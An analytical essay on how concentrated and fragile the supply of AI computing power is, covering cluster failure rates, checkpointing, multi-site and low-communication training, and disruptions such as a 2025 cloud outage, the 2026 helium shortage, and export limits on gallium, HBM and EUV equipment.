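Market shares don't measure how much the supply of computing power depends on one region. Suppose four cloud providers each own a quarter of the world's accelerators, and all four keep 60% of theirs in the same region. Losing one provider would remove 25% of the accelerators, while losing the region would remove 60%. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index by provider is 2,500, and it wouldn't change if all four moved everything into that region.

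The real index for cloud services, 1,410, has the same limitation. Akimitsu argues that a concentration figure is informative when its market boundary is set where substitution becomes hard. That boundary may be the whole market for a customer choosing a cloud company, but a region or even a single building for a training run in progress. Concentration in the whole market and in smaller areas can also change in opposite directions. Akimitsu cites research finding that American product markets became more concentrated nationally between 1990 and 2014 but less concentrated locally.

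Sites in one region may draw on the same power plants, transmission lines, water supply and long-distance fibre routes. They may also rely on the same provider's control software and the same local officials. Cloud companies reduce some of the resulting risks by dividing a region into zones with separate buildings and power equipment. This protects against a fire or a failed transformer, but much less against a heatwave or an electricity shortage on the regional grid.

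Virginia has the world's largest data-centre market by operating capacity. Webster and Willey report that the state accounted for 15% of the growth in US commercial electricity demand between 2021 and 2025. Much of that capacity serves websites and ordinary business software, so these figures do not measure how much AI training depends on Virginia. Counting accelerators by region would require the location and contents of each large site, which cloud companies don't publish consistently.

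According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the series behind the seven-month doubling of the largest AI data centre runs from xAI's Colossus 1 to 2028, so its later years depend on construction plans. The series also tracks only the largest site, so it doesn't show how the rest of the world's capacity is spread.

The largest site's computing power doubles every seven months, which means it grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year, compared with 2.5 for the computing power of chips sold each quarter. If both trends continued and installed capacity grew as fast as sales, the largest site's share of the world's computing power would rise by about 30% a year and double in a little over two and a half years. A single power failure could then interrupt a growing fraction of the world's computing power.

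A developer can limit the damage by moving the run elsewhere, and moving the data is the easy part. At 14 bytes per parameter, a full checkpoint of the hypothetical 500-billion-parameter model is 7 terabytes, which takes under ten minutes to transfer over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. At 4 bytes per token, its 30 trillion tokens of training data are 120 terabytes, which take less than three hours over the same link. The developer needs to store copies elsewhere beforehand, because the link out of the region may fail along with the power.

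Finding 100,000 free accelerators is much harder. The training software has to support them, and they need enough memory and a fast enough interconnect. The hypothetical developer has another 150,000 for experiments. If at least 100,000 of these are together in a different region, the main run can restart there within hours, but the developer has to give up the experiments running on them. If they are spread over five regions with 30,000 in each, the run can continue in one region at less than a third of its former speed, or the developer can try to train across several sites. If they are all in the region that failed, the developer has to find a cloud company with a spare cluster, and most clusters already have customers.

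## Network links and failures inside training clusters

Five clusters of 20,000 accelerators have as many chips as one cluster of 100,000. Whether they can do the same work depends on the links between them and on what happens to the other four when one cluster fails.

### Three levels of interconnect

Inside a rack, short high-speed links connect the accelerators directly. Network cards and several layers of switches connect the racks of a cluster, and optical fibre connects separate sites.

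*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that Meta built across neighbouring data-centre buildings. A message between racks in the same zone of a building takes 7 times as long as one between two GPUs in the same rack. A message between zones takes 15 times as long, and one between buildings takes 30 times as long. The links between zones and between buildings can carry only about 36% of the traffic that the GPUs could send if they all used those links at once.

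Developers therefore divide the work so that the most frequent exchanges travel the shortest distance. Tensor parallelism splits a single matrix multiplication among accelerators that sit close together, which must combine their results before the next multiplication can start. According to a 2024 count by Epoch AI, each layer of a standard language model has four such multiplications, and training passes through each layer twice. A model with 100 layers thus needs at least 800 of these exchanges in every training step, which processes one batch of data and then updates the parameters once.

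Pipeline parallelism assigns different layers to different accelerators, each of which passes its output to the next. Data parallelism gives each group of accelerators a complete copy of the model, called a replica, and its own share of the batch. The replicas then combine their gradients, the adjustments each has calculated for the model's parameters. This exchange is large, but it happens only once per step, so it can cross buildings or even regions. In its largest test, Meta kept each replica of 8,192 GPUs together and sent only gradients between buildings.

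### How waiting lowers utilisation

If accelerators have to wait for data, then

utilisation = utilisation without waiting × calculation time ÷ (calculation time + waiting time).

Suppose the invented developer, with its 500-billion-parameter model and 100,000 accelerators, uses batches of 60 million tokens. Each training step takes 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations, which the cluster completes in 1.8 seconds at 40% utilisation. If each replica occupies 1,000 accelerators, each accelerator holds the gradients for 500 million parameters, or 1 gigabyte at 2 bytes per parameter. Each accelerator has to send about 2 gigabytes to combine its gradients with those of the other 99 replicas.

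Salpekar and colleagues measured speeds of 40 to 45 gigabytes per second for such exchanges between zones. At 40 gigabytes per second, the exchange takes 0.05 seconds and utilisation falls only to 38.9%. If every accelerator sends at once over links with 1/2.8 of the capacity, the exchange takes 0.14 seconds and utilisation falls to 37.1%. If a fault cuts the speed to a twelfth of normal, the accelerators wait 0.6 seconds and utilisation falls to 30%.

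Developers can hide much of this waiting by sending the gradients of some layers while the accelerators are still calculating the others. But the usual method passes data around a ring of accelerators, so the slowest link limits the speed of the whole ring. According to *MCCL* (2026), slowdowns caused by congestion last 72 minutes on average. If utilisation falls from 40% to 30% for that long, the cluster loses the equivalent of 18 minutes of training at normal speed, even though it keeps running.

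### How often large runs stop

Meta recorded 419 interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Meta published the log in 2024, and *Mycroft* (2025) cites the number of interruptions.

A later Meta run with about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. With eight GPUs per server, that is one every 2.6 hours. The number of interruptions per GPU had fallen by about 40%, and the run spent 95% to 97% of its time training. Salpekar and colleagues break down the causes:

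| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory (HBM) | 155 | 22.9% |
| Devices on the server's internal links (PCIe) | 122 | 18.0% |
| Communication timeouts | 61 | 9.0% |
| GPU calculation faults | 50 | 7.4% |
| Software bugs | 48 | 7.1% |
| Wrong numerical results | 37 | 5.5% |
| Network switches and cables | 36 | 5.3% |
| All others | 169 | 24.9% |

High-bandwidth memory was the leading cause of interruptions as well as a bottleneck in production. Because the memory is in the same package as the logic, replacing it generally means replacing the whole accelerator.

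Network hardware accounts for 5.3% of the interruptions, or 14.3% if every timeout was a network fault. *MCCL* cites a more pessimistic estimate, that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first failure in under half an hour if each link between a network card and a switch lasted five years on average. The arithmetic is right, but the five-year life looks far too short for Meta's cluster. With one such link per GPU, it would imply about 17 link failures a day among 32,000 GPUs. Meta had 36 switch and cable interruptions in roughly 74 days, or about one every two days. Some links may have failed without stopping the run, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

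The causes of failures also vary between clusters. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a cluster of 504 GPUs, where a GPU dropped out of its server in two of the logged faults (11.8%), compared with 2.0% in data from larger clusters. Two events are weak evidence of how small clusters differ from large ones.

Wrong numerical results take much longer to trace than broken parts. The 37 interruptions of this kind came from only seven servers, but each took several hours to several days to investigate. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions of the Llama 3 run to such silent data corruption, and that Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini.

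The expected time between failures shrinks as the cluster grows:

time between failures in the cluster = average time between failures per accelerator ÷ number of accelerators.

Applying this formula to the failure rate at 32,000 GPUs gives one failure every 50 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues report one every 18 minutes, almost three times the predicted rate. They don't explain the difference, but new equipment and a larger network are plausible reasons. The formula assumes that every part fails independently at a constant rate. Shared defects break this assumption. In Meta's cluster, for example, a bug in the storage drives' built-in software caused a growing number of failures.

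Averages also don't show how irregular failures are. If failures occur at random, the chance of at least one in a period t is 1 − e^(−t/m), where m is the average time between them. When m is 2.6 hours, the chance of a failure within three hours is 68%. *FFTrainer* (2025) puts the chance at 91% for clusters with tens of thousands of GPUs, counting only GPU failures.

### Checkpoints, restarts and spare machines

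After a failure, an ordinary run loses the work since its last checkpoint and the time it needs to restart. Saving checkpoints takes time too, so

share of time lost ≈ saving time ÷ checkpoint interval + (half the interval + restart time) ÷ time between failures.

The calculation includes half the checkpoint interval because a failure comes, on average, midway between two checkpoints. The table uses Meta's failure rates and its restart time of 10 minutes at about 100,000 GPUs. The other values, a 3-minute restart at 32,000 GPUs and a 5-second pause in the run for each checkpoint, are invented.

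| Time lost to | 32,000 GPUs, checkpoint every 5 minutes | 100,000 GPUs, every 5 minutes | 100,000 GPUs, every 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving | 1.7% | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| Repeating work | 1.6% | 13.9% | 4.6% |
| Restarting | 1.9% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Total | 5.2% | 71.2% | 65.2% |

More frequent checkpoints help at 100,000 GPUs, but restarting takes up most of the lost time. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a run using ordinary synchronised training would spend only 44% of its time training at this scale. Their estimate counts only time lost to restarts, so the real share would be lower.

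Restarting takes so long because it involves finding a replacement machine, rebuilding the connections, loading the checkpoint and getting through a slow first step. Finding a replacement can take five minutes if the system returns all its GPUs to the company's general pool and requests them again. Keeping a few spare machines on standby removes most of that delay. Even with Meta's customised software, rebuilding the connections took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. *FFTrainer* cites a case where it took 1,000 seconds with only 2,048 GPUs, so software can matter more than the number of GPUs.

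The spares also have to cover machines away for repair. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, and that the vendor had to repair many of the failures. If that rate applied to servers, a 12,500-server cluster would lose 250 to 625 a month. If each repair took a week, roughly 60 to 145 servers would be missing at any time, so a reserve of about 1% would usually be enough.

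A well-run cluster of moderate size loses very little time to failures. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) claims 99% effective uptime on thousands of GPUs, after excluding machines that had failed before. By contrast, *ReviveMoE* reports that failures took up 56% of the training time of Meta's earlier OPT-175B model.

To avoid restarting the whole cluster, Salpekar and colleagues let the healthy replicas continue while the broken one recovers. It then copies the current parameters from a healthy replica and rejoins. They tested this on 98,000 GPUs, divided into 12 replicas across four buildings, by deliberately stopping one replica. On their estimate, each failure stops the whole run for 3 minutes, and 11 of the 12 replicas then work for the remaining 7 minutes of the repair:

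(8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 = 80% of time spent training.

The 80% figure depends on improvements that they had not yet tested at full scale. In the test, the run stalled for about three minutes when the replica failed and for another 100 seconds when it rejoined. With that 4.7-minute total, the same formula gives about 71%. Both results are much better than 44%, but the test was short, and nobody has shown that the method can sustain this rate for weeks at that size.

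Google's simulations also suggest that fast recovery matters more than a low failure rate, but only if real systems can reorganise as quickly as the simulated ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev et al., 2026) assumes that each chip fails once a year, so among 150,000 chips one fails every three and a half minutes. A run that can drop the affected chips and continue still does useful work 88% of the time, because the simulated system reorganises itself in tens of seconds. Dividing the chips into eight groups that don't wait for one another raises this to 98%. With 1.2 million chips, the run does useful work 58% of the time without this division and 88% with it.

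### Why a run has a maximum number of steps

Each step needs the parameters from the previous one, so extra accelerators can't perform two steps at once:

maximum number of steps = length of the run ÷ minimum time per step.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that one matrix multiplication, including the exchange of its results, takes at least 13.7 microseconds on a server with eight GPUs. With eight multiplications per layer, each layer takes about 110 microseconds, and a 100-layer model takes about 11 milliseconds per step. The hypothetical developer could therefore take at most 91 million steps in a million seconds. It needs only 500,000, so latency is far from limiting its run.

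The limit becomes tighter for larger models, because they usually have more layers and train on more data. A larger batch reduces the number of steps, but beyond a critical batch size, adding data to each step improves the model less and less. Epoch AI calculated that latency would cap training runs at between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² operations. In *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, it puts this latency wall at 2 × 10³¹ operations and finds that the time spent moving data limits much smaller runs, those beyond 2 × 10²⁸ operations.

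Either limit would move if batches could grow. The largest batch in the training of DeepSeek-V3 had 63 million tokens. Epoch AI later extrapolated from published experiments to a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens for a run with 2,000 trillion tokens of data. If that holds, such a run would need 1.8 million steps, instead of about 32 million at DeepSeek-V3's largest batch size. But no published experiment has come close to a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, so it is very uncertain where the limit lies.

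Distance adds to the minimum time per step. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre of fibre, so a signal takes 55 milliseconds to go around an 11,000-kilometre loop of American data centres. Combining gradients takes two trips, or 110 milliseconds, so at most about 240 million steps fit in 300 days. Even if the hypothetical developer could hide none of this delay, its steps would take only 6% longer.

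### Training across several sites

Bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry per second, is a larger obstacle than distance. The gradients of the 500-billion-parameter model come to 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Calculating them takes 1.8 seconds, but sending them over a 10-gigabit-per-second business internet connection would take 800 seconds. To send them in 0.08 seconds, the developer would need 100 terabits per second in each direction, and therefore dedicated fibre.

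Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* considers a much larger case, a 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites along 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Each site is near a gas power plant with spare capacity. The model has 72 trillion parameters, and each training step takes 4.8 seconds. Combining the gradients over links of 6 petabits (6,000 terabits) per second would take about 0.22 seconds and lengthen the run by at most 5%. The fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

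Developers have disclosed much less than this. Google trained its first Gemini model across several data centres, but Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that the number of sites and the distances between them are unclear. Google split the Gemini 2.5 run across nearby buildings. Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, according to Epoch AI. Microsoft has said it wants to train across regions, and one analyst puts its contracts with fibre companies at over $10 billion. But Azure's chief technology officer suggested that the sites would have to be fairly close together, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Azure CTO claims distribution of AI training is needed*.

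Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses as long as they can find enough power for them. Splitting a training run across several sites requires more permits and more complicated software, and a new training method that needs faster communication might not work across them. Each added link can also fail. If a run needs all 23 sites at once, and each is available 99.9% of the time independently of the others, the run can proceed only 97.7% of the time.

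### Low-communication methods

DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, lets each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. The original experiments used up to 500 steps between exchanges, which cut traffic 500-fold and slightly reduced the model's quality.

The loss grows with the number of separate copies. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites results in which going from one copy to eight had the same effect as dividing computing power by 1.5. It extrapolates to a sixfold penalty with 10,000 copies. But *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites evidence that these methods improve as models grow and can sometimes beat ordinary training.

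Decoupled DiLoCo, the newer method tested in the simulations above, sends a fragment of the model at each step while the calculation continues. Douillard and colleagues calculate that a 5-billion-parameter model trained at two sites, with one second of calculation per step, needs 1.7 gigabits per second instead of 104 to keep the chips busy 90% of the time. If the requirement grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a model 100 times larger would need 170 gigabits per second instead of 10,400.

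Researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model using eight groups of chips spread across four parts of the United States. Training ran at about the same speed as when all the chips were in one data centre, while ordinary training over the same links was more than ten times slower. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ordinary training, since a company planning a large run would install better links. In a separate comparison, models with up to 9 billion parameters trained using this method scored about as well as ones trained the ordinary way.

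Results over slower connections are less encouraging. *DiLoCoX* (2025) describes a method for training a 107-billion-parameter model over 1-gigabit-per-second links. It processed 357 times as many tokens per second as ordinary synchronised training, but its loss, a measure of prediction error, was 4.20 instead of 3.90. Even at that speed, 3,728 tokens per second, training on a trillion tokens would take more than eight years. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) finds a similar trade-off at 100 to 200 megabits per second, where methods that keep the chips busier produce a worse model for the same amount of training.

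By the end of 2025, the largest models trained over the public internet had used about a thousandth of the computing power of the frontier models. The biggest active network that Epoch AI found delivered 9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second, so it would take a little over three years to complete the hypothetical developer's eleven-day run. Such projects had been growing about twentyfold a year, but Epoch AI doubts that they will gather enough chips to reach the frontier this decade.

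### When one site can stand in for another

Suppose the invented developer divides its accelerators equally among four sites, A, B, C and D. If every site has to take part in every step, the run stops when

A + B + C + D

is true, so the developer has turned one single point of failure into four. If the software can continue without a missing site, the run stops only when A·B·C·D is true. Losing one site then removes a quarter of the throughput, and halving it takes the loss of two. As with a shared grid connection, a shared fibre route or control program would be a single point of failure.

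Spreading a run across several sites therefore protects it only if the software tolerates losing one. Decoupled DiLoCo does. The central program that merges its updates runs on ordinary processors, which are much easier to duplicate than accelerators. Decoupled DiLoCo can also combine different chips. In a test with a 2-billion-parameter model, groups using two kinds of Google TPU worked without waiting for one another. A replacement site may not need identical hardware, then, but each site still needs enough memory for a full copy of the model.

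Meta's test covered nearly 100,000 GPUs, but the buildings were close enough that one power failure could affect them all. Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across long distances, though that model was far smaller than the hypothetical developer's. Together, these results make it plausible that a developer with several large, well-connected sites could survive the loss of one. The methods don't create spare accelerators, so they help little if a developer has only one large site or its other sites are full.

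### Switches, transceivers and laser materials

Optical links need a transceiver at each end to convert electrical signals into light and back. In Epoch AI's 23-site example, each 6-petabit link uses about 7,500 channels of 800 gigabits per second. That implies roughly 345,000 transceivers for the whole ring, in addition to 5,520 switches. The $410 million estimate includes the fibre and switches but not the transceivers, which would add $1.7 billion at an assumed $5,000 each. That is still small next to the $150 billion cost of the servers, so price is unlikely to stop the project. It is less clear whether manufacturers could deliver that many transceivers on time.

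Clusters at a single site also need optical transceivers. If each of 100,000 accelerators requires two optical links, with a transceiver at each end, the cluster needs 400,000 transceivers. At the same ratio, the nine million accelerators that 2025 packaging capacity allowed would need 36 million. Epoch AI's component accounts leave out network parts, so they don't show whether transceivers or switches have held back accelerators in 2026.

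Supply may be most concentrated upstream of the transceivers. Many of their lasers use indium phosphide, and some short-range ones use gallium arsenide, so China's near-monopoly on gallium affects part of the network too. But we can't tell from China's share of the raw gallium market how many firms can make suitable lasers, or how much stock they hold.

A shortage of network parts would mainly delay new clusters. Meta's 32,000-GPU run had only 36 interruptions from switches and cables in about two and a half months, so a modest store of spares could keep an existing cluster running for a long time.

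## What happened when supplies were cut

Economists learn most from natural experiments, in which a disruption such as an earthquake hits some firms and spares similar ones for reasons unrelated to how well those firms were doing. Export bans usually don't qualify, because a government picks the target and the date, and buyers often stock up beforehand. For both kinds of disruption, the questions are what users lost, how long their stocks lasted, what replaced the lost supply, how far computing capacity fell, and what else changed at the time.

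### Disasters at American suppliers

Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, measured what happens to a firm when a natural disaster hits one of its suppliers. They linked suppliers to 2,051 customers from 1978 to 2013 using reports in which listed American firms must name any customer that accounts for more than 10% of their sales.

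The study counts a supplier as disrupted if a major disaster struck the county of its headquarters, where the average supplier has about 60% of its staff. It compares the sales growth of that supplier's customers with that of firms whose suppliers were not hit, adjusting for each firm's usual growth and for conditions in each quarter. The main results leave out suppliers within 300 miles of the customer, to avoid counting losses that the disaster caused the customer directly.

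The suppliers' sales growth fell by 3 to 5 percentage points for about three quarters. Their customers' sales growth fell by 2 to 3 points, with the largest drop about a year after the disaster. The customers' growth did not rise above normal afterwards, so they had apparently lost the sales rather than postponed them. When a disaster hit a firm that had supplied the customer earlier or would do so later, but was not supplying it at the time, the customer's sales growth did not fall.

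These suppliers accounted for only about 2.5% of their customers' costs. If the damage had been proportional to that share, a 4-point drop at the supplier would have taken about 0.1 points off the customer's growth. The measured effect was 20 to 30 times larger. For every dollar of sales that suppliers lost, customers lost $2.40.

Most of the damage came from suppliers that were hard to replace. The customer's growth fell by 4 to 5 percentage points when the supplier made differentiated products, but by only 0.2 points when it made standard goods. The gap was smaller for two other signs that a supplier is hard to replace, high research spending and many patents. Growth fell by 3 to 4 points when the supplier ranked high on either measure, and by 1 to 2 points when it ranked low.

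Leading-edge logic and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are hard to replace by all three measures, so the study is good evidence that losing a small supplier of parts like these can do far more damage than its share of costs suggests. But the study's averages can't predict the loss from a stoppage at TSMC, because the suppliers in the sample were mostly small and recovered within about a year.

### Japan after the 2011 earthquake

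Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020), in *Supply Chain Disruptions*, traced the effects of a single disaster across Japan, using a credit agency's records of who supplied whom among roughly half the country's firms. The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6% of national output, so most firms elsewhere were affected only through their business partners, if at all. The researchers compared firms' sales growth in the following year by how many supply links separated them from the disaster area.

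| Firm's relation to firms in the disaster area | Fall in sales growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Direct customer | 3.8 |
| Direct supplier | 3.1 |
| Customer's customer | 2.8 |
| Supplier's supplier | 2.1 |

Growth in the four prefectures fell by 2.2 percentage points. Given their share of output, this alone would have reduced national growth by about 0.1 points. Using a model fitted to the firms' data, the total reduction in national growth was estimated at 0.47 points. In the same model, the reduction would have been 0.21 points if no firm inside the disaster area had traded with a firm outside it. By this estimate, supply links caused more than half of the national loss.

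The national figure is less certain than the comparison between firms. Japan also lost a lot of electricity generation after the earthquake, and in another study Schnell and Weinstein attribute the long slump in industrial production to this loss. A power shortage that affected all firms equally would not explain why firms closer to the disaster area in the supply network did worse, but it could account for part of the fall in GDP.

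Japan's loss was much smaller than the worst cases in the Ecuador simulation, where the failure of two firms could stop over 90% of output. The earthquake may not have hit any such pair of firms. But Japanese firms could also draw on stocks, change suppliers and pay more, which supports treating the simulated losses as upper bounds.

### A cloud region fails for a day

The two disaster studies track sales over quarters and years, but a cloud outage can begin and end within a day. On 20 October 2025, a software fault disrupted Amazon's cloud region in Northern Virginia for about 14 hours. According to Amazon's published account, two automated programs interfered with each other and left a widely used database service without a network address. Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but customers had trouble starting new virtual machines (rented computers) until the afternoon.

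Machines that were already running kept working. The region's separate buildings and power supplies offered little protection, because the database had one address for the whole region. In an AND/OR diagram, that address would be a single point of failure for every service that used it.

The difference between running machines and new ones matters for a training run because failed servers have to be replaced. A run the size of Meta's 32,000-GPU one, with an interruption every 2.6 hours, would have stopped five or six times in 14 hours. If each failure had disabled a server, the run would have needed as many spares already running. A 100,000-GPU run with a failure every 18 minutes could have needed up to 47. A developer that had returned its spare machines to the general pool to save money might not have been able to get them back until the outage ended.

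This is a calculation rather than a measurement. The outage shows how a shared service can fail across a region, but Amazon's account gives no figures for accelerators or training runs, so we can't tell from it how much training stopped.

### Helium after the closure of the Strait of Hormuz

In 2026, the war with Iran cut the chip industry off from about a third of the world's helium. Qatar extracts helium from natural gas and ships nearly all of it through the Strait of Hormuz. The country produced 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. Qatar halted production on 2 March after Iranian strikes, and the war closed the strait to most commercial shipping.

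Chip factories use helium to cool wafers, find leaks in vacuum chambers and carry reactive gases. Helium conducts heat very well and reacts with almost nothing, and no other affordable gas has both properties.

Qatar said the strikes had cut its annual helium exports by 14% and that repairs could take up to five years, Hindustan Times reported in *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI*. But 14% of Qatar's output is about 9 million cubic metres, less than 5% of world supply. The rest of the loss came from the production halt and the closed strait, so most of the supply could return well before the repairs are finished.

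The helium shortage reached buyers quickly. Airgas, an American supplier, told one customer it would get no more than half of its normal monthly demand and added a surcharge. Short-term prices more than doubled. According to *A Helium Shortage Is About to Hit the Chip Industry* (Small, 2026), about 200 of the special containers that carry liquid helium were stuck in the strait when the war began, and moving them back into position could take months.

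In March, Tom's Hardware expected chip factories to feel the shortage within weeks. But in April, TSMC's chief financial officer said the company bought from several suppliers in different regions, held safety stocks and expected no near-term effect on operations, according to ARY News' *TSMC says war not expected to impact material supply in 'near term'* (2026). SK Hynix had also said it had enough helium.

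CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* (2026) still described a helium shortage in mid-October, and about 30% of world supply was still missing in early November, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). A chemist Marketplace interviewed had not heard of any chip plant closing. Polar Semiconductor, a small American chipmaker, said one of its three helium suppliers had restricted deliveries.

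A stock lasts longer when a firm loses only part of its supply:

weeks until the stock runs out = stock, in weeks of normal use ÷ share of supply lost.

A factory with ten weeks of helium in stock can keep running for 33 weeks if it loses 30% of its deliveries, but for only about 11 if it loses 88%. Taiwan may be closer to the second case. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* that Qatar supplied nearly 88% of Taiwan's imports of rare gases, which include helium, in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier.

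About 36 weeks passed between Qatar's halt and early November. A factory that lost 88% of its helium and replaced none would have needed 31 weeks' supply in stock to last that long. Liquid helium slowly boils away in storage, so few firms are likely to have held that much. Taiwan's chipmakers must therefore have found other suppliers, used less, or depended less on Qatar than the import figures suggest.

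Other suppliers probably mattered most. Yu (2026) reports in *Helium shock threatens advanced chipmaking as Asia shifts dependence to the US* that helium supply was shifting from Qatar to the United States by July. This shift creates a new dependence, which Wang (2026) warns about in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*. The US government can no longer draw on its large helium reserve, which it sold in 2024.

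TSMC's sales show no sign of a helium shortage. They reached $35.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026, the company forecast at least $39 billion for the second, and it later raised its growth forecast for the year to 44%. Sales depend on prices as well as volumes, so a small loss of output might not show up in them, but a serious one probably would. Sales figures are better evidence than the companies' assurances, because chipmakers have a strong incentive to reassure their customers.

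The closure also threatened Taiwan's electricity supply, because about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas normally passes through the strait (Axios, *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom*). In April, TSMC said that the authorities had secured enough gas to last until at least May and were looking for more (Avcıoğlu, 2026, *TSMC no prevé que la guerra en Oriente Medio interrumpa el suministro*). If the whole grid is short, a chip factory can't outbid other users for electricity as easily as it can for helium, so a longer gas interruption could have done more harm.

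The helium market was in surplus in 2025, with falling prices, so there was some slack to absorb the loss. Demand for chips was also soaring, so chip prices are a bad measure of the damage. Axios quotes fund managers at BlackRock who attribute the jump in chip prices to demand and think supply explanations are misplaced.

### Why a cheap input can still stop production

When the price of helium doubled, chipmakers were barely affected. This fits Akimitsu's argument that a price rise matters only in proportion to the input's share of total cost. As that share approaches zero, the price stops mattering, but the product still can't be made without the input. Akimitsu concludes that minerals such as gallium threaten the AI industry because they could become unavailable, not because they could become expensive.

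The effect of higher prices can be small. Airgas's helium surcharge was $13.50 per hundred cubic feet, or about $4.80 per cubic metre. If TSMC used a tenth of the world's helium and paid this surcharge on all of it, it would pay about $90 million more a year, less than 0.1% of its annual sales at the rate of early 2026.

Price matters again if the only substitute is extremely expensive. A physicist told Marketplace that neon might cost 10,000 times as much as helium. If helium were 0.01% of the cost of making a chip and the factory needed the same volume of neon, switching would roughly double that cost. Chipmakers would then have to decide whether the chip was still worth making.

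A low cost share also protects buyers, a point missing from the argument. Helium is such a small part of a chip's cost that a chipmaker can pay almost any price for it, while a balloon seller can't. Suppose chip factories normally use a quarter of the world's helium. After a 30% loss, the remaining 70% is still nearly three times what they need, provided they can outbid other users. A shortage of a cheap input becomes dangerous to chipmakers when the loss exceeds what other users can give up, or when something prevents the remaining supply from reaching the highest bidder.

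Long-term contracts can prevent this for a while, and so can a lack of containers. An export ban can do it for much longer.

### China's limits on gallium and germanium

China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023. In December 2024 it banned their export to the United States, a day after the US government announced new limits on exports of memory and chipmaking equipment to China. In November 2025 it suspended the ban for about a year but kept the licensing system.

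The price of gallium outside China rose sharply, but new suppliers did not appear quickly. Akimitsu's concentration index for gallium production rose from 9,401 in 2020 to 9,804 in 2025 as the last producers outside China stopped, which implies that China's share grew from about 97% to 99%. Rivals are lacking because the market is tiny and a new producer would risk losing its customers as soon as China sold freely again. Geology does not explain it, since gallium is a by-product of aluminium ores, which many countries have.

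Akimitsu documents the price rise but no fall in chip output. The effect on accelerators was probably small, because their logic is made of silicon, and gallium matters mainly for some lasers in network links and for power electronics. TSMC also makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips in Taiwan, which the ban did not cover. A licence requirement delays some exports and blocks others, so it cuts supply much less than a complete stop would.

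A government has used gallium as a chokepoint, but the case is weak evidence of what happens when the material runs out. Two years of higher prices were not enough to bring a second large source into production.

### US limits on memory for China

At the start of December 2024, the United States restricted sales of HBM to China and gave sellers until the end of the month to comply. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers that month, worth about $1.4 billion, according to Epoch AI. The global HBM market averaged $1.5 billion a month in 2024.

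At $200 each, these were probably older or smaller stacks. At the $12 per gigabyte used earlier, $200 buys about 17 gigabytes, compared with 36 in each stack of Nvidia's B300. If a Chinese accelerator needed eight stacks, this one month of shipments would supply 875,000 accelerators. If 500,000 accelerators were made a year, the stacks would last 21 months, until about September 2026.

Chinese firms also had stocks from earlier months, and the true rate of use is uncertain. But the calculation shows that firms could build their 2025 accelerators from memory they already owned, so China's output that year is weak evidence of the memory limits' effect. The effect will be clearer when the stocks run low and Chinese factories need to supply enough HBM of their own. CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary memory chips, is developing HBM.

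For the rest of the world, the limits moved memory from one set of buyers to another. They explain only part of the rise in the American designers' share of HBM during 2025, because those designers' demand was also growing quickly. Japanese suppliers suffered when their customers stopped buying, but the memory makers had other customers waiting and could avoid most of a similar loss.

China's losses in 2025 also had more than one cause. Besides the memory limits, US export rules left Nvidia with unsold H20 chips, a model designed for the Chinese market. Losing imported accelerators directly reduced China's supply of computing power, but it also increased demand for domestic ones such as Huawei's. A change in Huawei's sales that year therefore doesn't show the effect of the memory limits alone.

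### Chipmaking without EUV

Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that US controls also extend to chipmaking equipment, including ASML's EUV machines. ASML has never shipped one to China, so unlike in the other cases, Chinese factories had no EUV machines to keep using and no stock to run down.

Chipmakers cut off from extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines did more work on older deep-ultraviolet machines instead. Deep-ultraviolet light has a longer wavelength and can't print the finest patterns in one exposure, so the factory splits each of these patterns into several and prints them one after another. Each additional exposure takes machine time and can introduce a misalignment. In 2023, analysts who took apart a new Huawei phone found a 7-nanometre processor made this way by SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker.

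A working chip is not evidence that a factory can make many of them. In the earlier example, a wafer with room for 30 accelerators produced about 20 at a die yield of 70%. At a yield of 35%, it would produce about 10, and the factory would need twice as many wafers for the same output. If the extra exposures also made each wafer take longer, output would fall further. Chips made on an older process are slower or use more power, so the buyer needs more chips or more electricity for the same throughput.

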